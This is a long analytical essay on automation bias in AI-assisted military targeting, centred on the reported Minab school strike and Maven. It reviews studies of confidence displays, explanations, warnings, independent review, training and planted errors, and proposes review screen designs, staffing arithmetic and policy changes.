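A detector can display its confidence along with its label, such as "launcher, 60 percent" instead of "launcher". In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this kind of display on 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, where an aid advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others could see its confidence change during the flight. Those who saw the changing value, which they could read at a glance, stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that turned out to be wrong.

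The meal experiment was less encouraging. Some participants who saw the suggestion immediately also saw a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and participants who saw only the explanation. A percentage may be more useful to a pilot who can watch it fall and has time to change course than to someone answering a single question.

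A confidence value fails when it measures the wrong thing. Pentagon investigators found that confidence in the military classification of the Minab site stayed high throughout the targeting process, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express' retelling of Bloomberg's reporting. A graded confidence value taken from that process would also have been high.

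The value should fall as the evidence ages. Suppose an analyst was 95 percent sure of a building's military use seven years ago, and 2 percent of such buildings turn civilian each year. The chance that this one has stayed military is 0.98⁷, or about 87 percent, so confidence today should be 0.95 × 0.98⁷, or about 82 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but a command could estimate the real rate by rephotographing a random sample of its old targets.

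### Explanations and evidence that is quick to check

An explanation can make automation bias worse. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave online participants an AI's advice on law school admission test questions and on the tone of product reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. A targeting tool might explain the label "barracks" by pointing to a perimeter wall, a nearby jetty and a position beside a naval compound. A school that used to be part of the compound could have all three features, so the explanation would give an analyst a reason to accept the label without helping them check it.

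Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do help. Across five experiments, 731 online participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit. People followed wrong suggestions less often when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, such as a highlighted route. Tracing a highlighted route takes much less effort than solving the maze, and a route that runs through a wall is obviously wrong.

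Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not allow this. A maze contains everything a person needs to check the answer, but a target folder may contain only the mistaken record and material copied from it.

For a fixed target, the closest equivalent to a highlighted route is a recent photograph beside an old one, with the changes outlined. Albergotti reports that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military. Software that compares images pixel by pixel already existed, but reviewers commonly sent a target to it only after noticing an anomaly. Running it on every planned target would remove the need to notice an anomaly first and might take the reviewer a minute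 per target.

A change detector also reacts to shadows, seasonal changes and parked lorries, and people would learn to ignore it if it produced too many such alerts. Paired photographs would not have helped much with the embassy in Belgrade either, because it had no markings visible from above.

### Source, date and shared origin beside each claim

Provenance helps most if the reviewer can see it without clicking, since readers of chatbot answers seldom open the sources. Beside the word "barracks", the screen can show who identified the building as one, from what evidence, and when someone last observed it. Items that go back to the same report can appear as one entry with a count, so that twelve items repeating two reports appear as two entries.

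A target's record should have separate fields for "last observed" and "last reviewed", and a review that adds no new evidence should leave the "last observed" date unchanged. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), staff reviewed the building in Minab several times from 2019 on, but nobody updated the targeting database. A screen that showed only the date of the last review would have made the old record look current.

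This design takes little of the reviewer's time but a lot of engineering. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. A display can trace a claim only through systems it can reach, so it should also list the ones it cannot. Otherwise the reviewer may mistake a missing connection for a lack of contrary evidence.

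### Contrary evidence as prominent as support

In *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Cook and Smallman (2008) tested whether the way evidence is displayed affects this bias in 27 trained naval analysts and reservists. Each scenario gave the analysts a balanced set of evidence for and against a hypothesis. They tended to select the supporting evidence, but less so when a graphical layout showed how each item bore on the hypothesis than when they read the items as text. Showing them other analysts' assessments did not significantly reduce this tendency. With either layout, they ranked the most supportive evidence as the most important.

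This is one of the more relevant tests for military intelligence because the participants were trained in the work and the researchers recorded which evidence they selected. A modest change to the display made their selection more balanced but did not remove the bias. The sample was small, and the participants did not have to find the conflicting items themselves because these were already in the folder.

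In practice, the software must look for contrary evidence. In Andrew Moore's hypothetical example, an officer received 15,000 items supporting his suspicion because he had asked only for support. A better tool would search for evidence for and against the suspicion, whatever the user typed, and give both sets of results equal space. If the search finds nothing against it, a reviewer may read "no contrary evidence" as clearance to proceed, even when the system has searched only the record that contains the mistake. A message such as "Nothing found in three sources; two sources not searched" is longer but harder to misread.

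### Warnings that people can dismiss and warnings that block

Hospitals have long experience with on-screen warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts. Many of those decisions may have been right, since doctors often have a good reason to prescribe a combination of drugs that the software flags.

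Blocking the order changes behaviour more. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that left doctors almost no way to continue with an order combining the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic. Clinicians responded as intended in 57 percent of cases with the alert and 14 percent in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

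A targeting system could warn a reviewer that an image is old, or refuse approval until she has a newer one. The better choice depends on how often the warnings identify a real problem. Suppose 600 of 1,000 planned targets have images more than three years old, and 12 of those 600 buildings have become civilian. A reviewer who investigates the warnings will find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50 and may soon start dismissing them. If the software also checks for visible changes and public listings, it might cut the 600 warnings to 60 that include ten of the 12 buildings. Blocking approval of those 60 is then reasonable, but the reviewer will get no warning about the other two buildings.

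A missing warning can mislead users as badly as a false one. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, an account of the Minab strike, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that neither the underlying data nor the detection of flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. If both statements are correct, staff were relying on the system for a check it did not perform. The screen could easily have displayed "age of imagery: not checked".

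### Central Command's changes to Maven

After the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relayed Bloomberg's account in September 2026, reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added open-source data on civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, and Pentagon officials stress that it does not select or remove targets by itself.

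The other public accounts of these changes also repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not corroborate one another. But they preserve different details, including both sides of a disagreement about whether the changes will work.

In the favourable view, software can search more places than a tired reviewer can. Bloomberg's source said the new tools would catch "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". According to The Decoder, some targeting experts also hope for automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps, with any anomalies sent to a person. There was plenty of public evidence about the school in Minab for such tools to find. Just Security says the school had been online for years and its civilian function was visible in open-source satellite images, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

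Some defence officials and experts privately consider the chances of another Minab still high, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian news site 72news.ru. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian casualties often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The biggest risk, he says, is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In the same article, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that operators have very little time to review the material, and that a design flaw can do outsized damage when a machine combines so much of the intelligence.

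Whether the changes add independent evidence depends on what the software reads. If it rechecks the Defense Intelligence Agency's record, it can detect that two entries conflict, but not that all of them are out of date. Open-source data such as a school's website or a public map do not come from an American target database, so a conflict between them and the record is a reason to stop.

A search that finds nothing proves much less, since a village clinic may have no website and its staff may not post online. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school. A public listing should therefore make somebody look at the building without automatically taking it off the target list, and the absence of a listing should never count towards approval.

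The new checks could save lives even if reviewers rely on them too much. Suppose reviewers would have caught half of the civilian buildings themselves, but stop looking once Maven has searched. The checks are then an improvement only if Maven catches more than half. The relayed accounts don't include the share Maven catches. Central Command could measure it by running the checks on old records of sites whose current use it already knows, including some that have since become schools or clinics.

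The changes also do not give staff more time to act on a flag. Defense One (2026) concluded from the Minab strike that the speed of target selection had overwhelmed the command's ability to verify targets against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's data. If Maven flags 100 buildings on the evening before an attack and the staff can investigate only 20, somebody will have to postpone the strikes on the other 80 or approve them unverified. Lewis says that militaries seldom request features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. Central Command now has some of these features, but they will achieve little if a flag can't delay a strike.

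### An approval screen for a seven-year-old image

In an invented example, the target is a two-storey building at the edge of a naval compound. The newest image in its folder is seven years old, the reported age of the imagery in the Minab case. The existing screen shows the reviewer a marker on a map, the label "naval barracks", a confidence of 95 percent and the words "reviewed three months ago". A button marked "approve" appears below them. The software allows her to press it within five seconds.

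The redesigned screen divides the decision into five steps and uses most of the designs discussed above.

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What she must open | What she must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own judgement | The old image with "seven years old" in large type, beside an empty frame for a current one; no label or recommendation | The image at full resolution | Military, civilian or cannot tell, and the visible features behind her answer |
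| 2. The record | The label, who assigned it and when anyone last observed the building; later reviews in a separate list | The original report behind the label | Whether anything in the record shows the building's present use |
| 3. Contrary evidence | Analysts' notes, public maps and listings, and the names of any databases the search could not reach | Every item that conflicts with the label | How she resolved each conflict, or that it remains open |
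| 4. New evidence | A current image beside the old one, with changes outlined | Both images | The present use of the building and what supports it |
| 5. Decision | "Return for vetting" and "request more evidence"; "approve" stays inactive until step 4 is complete | Her own entries from steps 1 to 4 | Her name and decision |

At the first step, the reviewer sees a rectangular roof and a yard. She selects "cannot tell", and the software requests a new satellite image. The record shows that the label comes from one report and that the three reviews since then cited no new observation. The display has lowered the label's confidence to 82 percent to allow for the age of the evidence. The search for contrary evidence brings up another analyst's note mentioning a new wall between the building and the compound. She records the conflict as open and moves on to the next target while she waits for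 the image.

The new photograph arrives the following morning. It shows the wall, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, which are among the signs Just Security lists for the school in Minab. The watchtowers in the old image are gone. With the approval button still inactive, she records "probably a school" and returns the target for vetting.

The case is harder if cloud covers the site for three days and the search finds no notes or listings. The target's status then remains "present use unverified", whatever the confidence value. The commander loses little by leaving the building off the list for the first night. The system should also offer an override, since the hospital trial showed that a block can do harm in an urgent case. The override would require the commander's name, the reason for not waiting and the harm expected from delay. A commander could enter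 these in less than a minute for a missile launcher about to fire, but would find it difficult to complete them honestly for an old building.

Suppose the reviewer needs one minute for her own judgement, two for the record, two for the contrary evidence and three to compare the images. At eight minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 133 staff hours, or a little under seven hours for 20 reviewers. That fits within the 24 to 48 hours Albergotti gives for the last review before a strike. If only 200 of the targets had images older than the command's cut-off, the same staff could review those in 80 minutes. Getting 200 new images in time might be much harder than finding people to look at them.

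The software would automatically record which items the reviewer opened and for how long, so she would only have to write down her judgements. Anyone checking this log could spot a reviewer who closes every photograph after two seconds, but could not tell whether someone who left one open for two minutes took in what it contained. The same problem appeared in Manzey's experiments.

Staff under pressure may also satisfy the software's requirement without answering the question. If the button becomes active whenever the folder contains a recent image, somebody will eventually upload a recent image obscured by cloud. The software therefore has to require a recorded observation of the building's current use, based on evidence that does not come from the old record. Software can check that the entry exists and has a recent date, but another person would have to read it to judge its quality.

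## Review procedures, training and rules

A log can record what a reviewer opened and wrote, but another person has to judge the quality of the entry. Commands can assign someone to do this, change what reviewers are held accountable for, or train them differently. Researchers have tested all three measures, mostly on students, with mixed results.

### Two people watching one aid

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a test of adding a second person. She and her colleagues gave 144 students the kind of simplified flight simulation used in their 1999 study, with 48 working alone and 96 in crews of two. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

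On average, the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages made no difference, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify its instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) is the published version of this experiment, so it does not confirm the result independently. A parallel NASA study found the same errors among pilots in crews of two, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

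The student experiment was large enough to detect a big benefit from a second crew member, but not necessarily a small one. If two crew members had each missed 31 percent of the events independently, they would both have missed about 10 percent of them, or 0.6 of the six. The standard error of the difference between crews and individuals was about 0.4 events, so a fall from 1.85 to 0.6 would almost certainly have been visible.

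However, these crews were a poor model of two people reviewing a target. The co-pilot watched the same display while working through multiplication problems and could not press the response buttons. Each student could also assume that the other was watching. The result is good evidence against putting a second person in front of the same screen, but it does not show what a second person with separate evidence would find.

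### What makes a second review independent

The second reviewer needs sources that the first did not use. If the first compared a building with the target database, the second should start with a recent photograph or a public map. Software can undermine this separation without anyone noticing. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays an investigation by The Intercept, reports that service members now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of military operations. If Maven also helped select the target, the proposal and the assessment may rely on the same data.

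The second reviewer should also give her verdict before she sees the first. Otherwise she may look for reasons to agree with her colleague, as the air-threat adviser on the Vincennes accepted what his shipmates told him. But withholding advice can also make people more likely to disregard it when it is correct. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found this effect when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person and the AI's advice was delayed or shown only in some cases, although both methods reduced overreliance. Hiding a colleague's verdict might have a similar effect, so the command should compare the two verdicts afterwards and investigate any disagreement.

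Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and each reviewer stops 70 percent of the wrong targets but also 5 percent of the sound ones. One reviewer stops 14 wrong targets and 49 sound ones. If either of two independent reviewers can stop a target, they stop about 18 wrong ones and 96 sound ones. The second reviewer catches about four more mistakes but sends about 47 more sound targets back for another look. The extra review is worthwhile for buildings, which can still be struck a week later, but much less so for missile launchers that are about to move.

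A second reviewer needs the authority to suspend a target until someone answers her objection with evidence. Review does not help if she can only express concern. Before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer questioned the target's location by telephone, but the target stayed on the list.

A reviewer must also be able to use her authority to send targets back without harming her career. Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets push people from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. A commander notices a delayed target the same day, but may never learn that an approved one was wrong. A command could partly correct this by counting a target as finished work when a reviewer sends it back with reasons.

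### Accountability for accuracy or speed

In their 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their decisions made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

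*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from a test closer to military work. In it, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

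Incentives can also affect how people use advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes overreliance partly to the way incentives usually work, and found in an experiment with 180 people that a redesigned scheme reduced it significantly. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) used the prospect of losing money to put pressure on people trying to spot fake reviews. The paper first reported that people rejected bad AI advice more often when the stakes were higher, but a later version qualified this, finding that pressure could also make reliance worse.

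What a command holds a reviewer accountable for probably matters as much as whether it holds her accountable at all. Suppose she works a 12-hour shift, always has more targets waiting and earns one point for each target she finishes. At 30 minutes each, she finishes 24. At 20 seconds each, she finishes 2,160, and if 2 percent of targets are wrong, about 43 of those are errors. Even if the longer check catches every error, she earns more points with the quick one unless she loses about 50 points for each wrong approval. If her command discovers only one wrong approval in ten, the penalty has to be about 500 points. Few commands would set a penalty that high, so a score based on volume will usually reward hasty checks.

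### Training with the aid's mistakes

Warning people that a tool can fail is less effective than letting them see it fail. In Bahner's earlier process-control experiment, participants who saw the aid make false diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only been told it might be wrong.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different kind of failure with 24 engineering students. All received a warning that the aid was fallible, and for half, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults during training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students on a similar task. Half received a wrong diagnosis early in the main session, and all received one at the end. The table compares these experiments with the training in Skitka's study of crews.

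| Training or experience | Errors it reduced | Errors it did not reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka: an explanation of both kinds of automation error | Wrong instructions followed: 2.59 of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training | Unannounced events missed |
| Bahner: two missed alarms | Next unannounced fault missed: 18%, compared with 80% | False diagnosis followed: 74% overall, with no difference between groups |
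| Reichenbach: one wrong diagnosis | Next wrong diagnosis followed: 4.5%, compared with 20.4% | Not tested |

Bahner's result suggests that people who see an aid fail learn to distrust only the function that failed. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely when it raised no alarm, but were no more careful about its diagnoses. An analyst who has seen a detector overlook launchers may therefore still believe it when it labels a school as a barracks. Training should include examples of both missed objects and wrong labels, and of a chatbot that draws a false conclusion from a genuine document. It should also include a target with an outdated database entry, along with the current photograph the analyst would need to discover the problem.

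People can also learn the same lesson from one failure during real work. The students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned did almost as well as the others at the second missed alarm, because they had already experienced the first. In targeting, though, that first failure could be a strike on the wrong building.

In Reichenbach's experiment, an early failure affected checking for the whole session, which lasted up to two hours. Participants who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others. This difference is small compared with the difference in errors, and the error rates are based on only 11 people who followed the last wrong diagnosis. Five of those 11 had opened every necessary reading, but four of the five seemed not to have taken in what they saw.

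*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since students in Skitka's study still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions after the most effective training. How often analysts would need a refresher is unknown, because none of these experiments tested people weeks later and the West Point survey did not train anyone.

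### Planted errors

Airport security combines that refresher with a test. Software inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the weapon was not real. Supervisors can see how many of these images each screener finds.

A command could do the same with target folders. Suppose it plants 20 known errors among 1,000 real targets and a reviewer finds 14, or 70 percent. If she also finds seven real errors, the best estimate is that there were ten and she missed three. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had no such estimate, because nobody knew how many false classifications the crews had correctly rejected. But with only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 percent, so supervisors should combine several weeks of results before judging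 anyone.

Planted errors can also show whether a second reviewer is independent. If two reviewers each miss 20 out of 100 planted errors, they should have only about four misses in common if they work independently. If they have 15 in common, the second reviewer is mostly repeating the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both use the same database.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A folder with coordinates in the middle of the sea is too easy. Better examples would come from past mistakes, such as a database entry that still listed a barracks after the building had become a clinic. The software also has to withdraw every planted target as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that none can reach a unit that might fire on it. At 30 minutes per folder, the 20 extra reviews take ten staff hours. They also make errors more common, which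 may make reviewers better at noticing them.

### How the number of targets sets the depth of review

Reviewing 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of 20 reviewers. At 20 seconds each, it takes less than six staff hours, or about 17 minutes per reviewer. If the strikes begin tomorrow and nobody adds staff, the reviewers cannot spend 30 minutes on every target, even if the rules require it.

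The time available to review each target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. The table assumes 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day without a break.

| Targets per day | Time per target, one reviewer | Time each, two separate reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 480 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5,000 | 3 minutes | 1½ minutes |
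| 43,200 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |

A commander who orders 5,000 targets a day from this staff in effect limits each review to three minutes. In that time, a reviewer can compare two photographs that are already on the screen, but she can't obtain a new one or ask another agency what it knows. If she approves a wrong target, investigators should first ask who set the daily target number. A rule requiring 30 minutes per target limits this staff to 480 targets a day, so commanders will resist it or ask for more reviewers.

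Staff can spend more time on each of the riskier targets. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 targets have old imagery or civilians nearby. Spending thirty minutes on each of these takes 100 of the 240 available hours and leaves about ten minutes for each of the others. This depends on recognising the risky targets beforehand, and nothing in the databases indicated that the building in Belgrade was one. Reviewers should therefore also give the longer check to a random sample of the targets that seem safe.

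Human review is much more feasible for targets that a command has listed in advance. Five people working 40-hour weeks could review 1,000 buildings at 30 minutes each in two and a half weeks. Just before an attack, they would need to check only what had changed since that review.

### Which rules cover decision-support software

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. They argue that policymakers have paid less attention to such software because of an assumption that it preserves human judgement.

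In American targeting, the law of war applies whatever software a command uses, and an authorised officer must still validate each target. But there is no rule specific to decision-support software, such as a minimum time for reviewing its recommendations or a duty to consult evidence the software did not supply.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and to require operators to review every such target carefully at each stage. They also propose mandatory legal reviews of the software, readable records of how it reached its outputs, and training in how it fails. The records would help investigators, but they are not independent evidence for a recommendation, because both can rest on the same outdated entry. A duty of careful review will achieve little unless commands limit the number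 of targets or provide enough reviewers.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, is broad enough to cover decision support. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. But it is not legally binding, and it does not specify what the training should contain or how to test whether it works.

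A United Nations group of governmental experts has been drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its working drafts have described these as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it falls outside that description, even if the person takes only two seconds to do so.

American policy has meanwhile put more weight on speed. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the department's 2026 AI strategy as prioritising speed. A strategy that prioritises speed can still leave room for review, but someone has to be responsible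 for it.

### What auditors found in 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Responsible AI Division had three of its ten authorised posts filled in February. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had problems that collaboration could have eased.

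GAO also surveyed officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reports that six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's six responsible-AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and results from ten projects cannot be generalized to the rest. The survey shows weak oversight of how the department develops and monitors AI, but it did not measure whether analysts check targets.

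The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. Division staff who ask for a slower launch work for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose mission is to accelerate the adoption of AI. CDAO's *Organization* page describes its approach to speed as "shattering bureaucratic inertia".

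In May, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed a different safeguard, the department's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which had a deadline at the end of 2025. The inspector general found that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives, according to Al Jazeera, which relayed The Intercept's account in Arabic. The department had also stopped funding a platform for recording civilian harm and suspended the plan's steering committee. In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) report that the backlash may lead to the program's partial restoration.

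Civilian-harm specialists could have provided a nearly independent second review, since they check targets for signs of civilian life that the targeting staff may have missed. Truthout reports that Central Command's civilian-harm staff fell from ten people to one. At 30 minutes per target, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 12 weeks to review 1,000 targets.

### The case for speed

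Review takes time that a commander may not have. Suppose that half of all mobile missile launchers leave their positions within 30 minutes of being seen. Of 100 launchers, 99 will still be there after a 20-second review, about 83 after eight minutes and 50 after half an hour. Each launcher that escapes may fire at a city or an airfield. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want stricter rules but acknowledge that faster targeting can bring "decisive military advantages" against a strong opponent.

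Rejecting good advice also does harm. In the example of two independent reviewers, 96 sound targets went back for another look. If one was an air defence radar, the delay could allow it to help shoot down an aircraft that night. Automated aids can also improve overall performance while causing new mistakes. In Skitka's comparison, students with an aid responded correctly to 89 percent of all events and students without one to 84 percent, even though the aided students missed many more of the few events that the aid did not flag. If a command made its analysts ignore such an aid, they would avoid the new mistakes but make more mistakes overall.

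The argument that review delays strikes is strongest for mobile targets, but even those strikes are not always delayed. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach a launcher, a reviewer can spend 30 of them looking for contrary evidence, as long as she can still call off the attack. For buildings, staff can check the records long before a war.

Mistakes also waste time and weapons. The inspector general warned that the cuts to civilian-harm work could make American operations less effective as well as endanger civilians, according to Al Jazeera. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman and critic of the cuts, told The Intercept that they lead to wasted munitions, failed strikes and weaker alliances. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This argument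 is persuasive for testing tools before use, since a tool that fails in battle is useless. It is weaker for reviewing individual targets, where an extra half-hour can do real military harm even if it prevents a mistake.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Adding more approvals at the same pace would not resolve that concern. A command with 50 mobile launchers and 950 buildings on its target list can review the two groups at different paces. At 30 minutes each, the buildings need 475 hours of review, most of which staff can do before the first aircraft takes off. A country under surprise attack would not have that time to prepare, so its staff would have to keep the lists current in peacetime.
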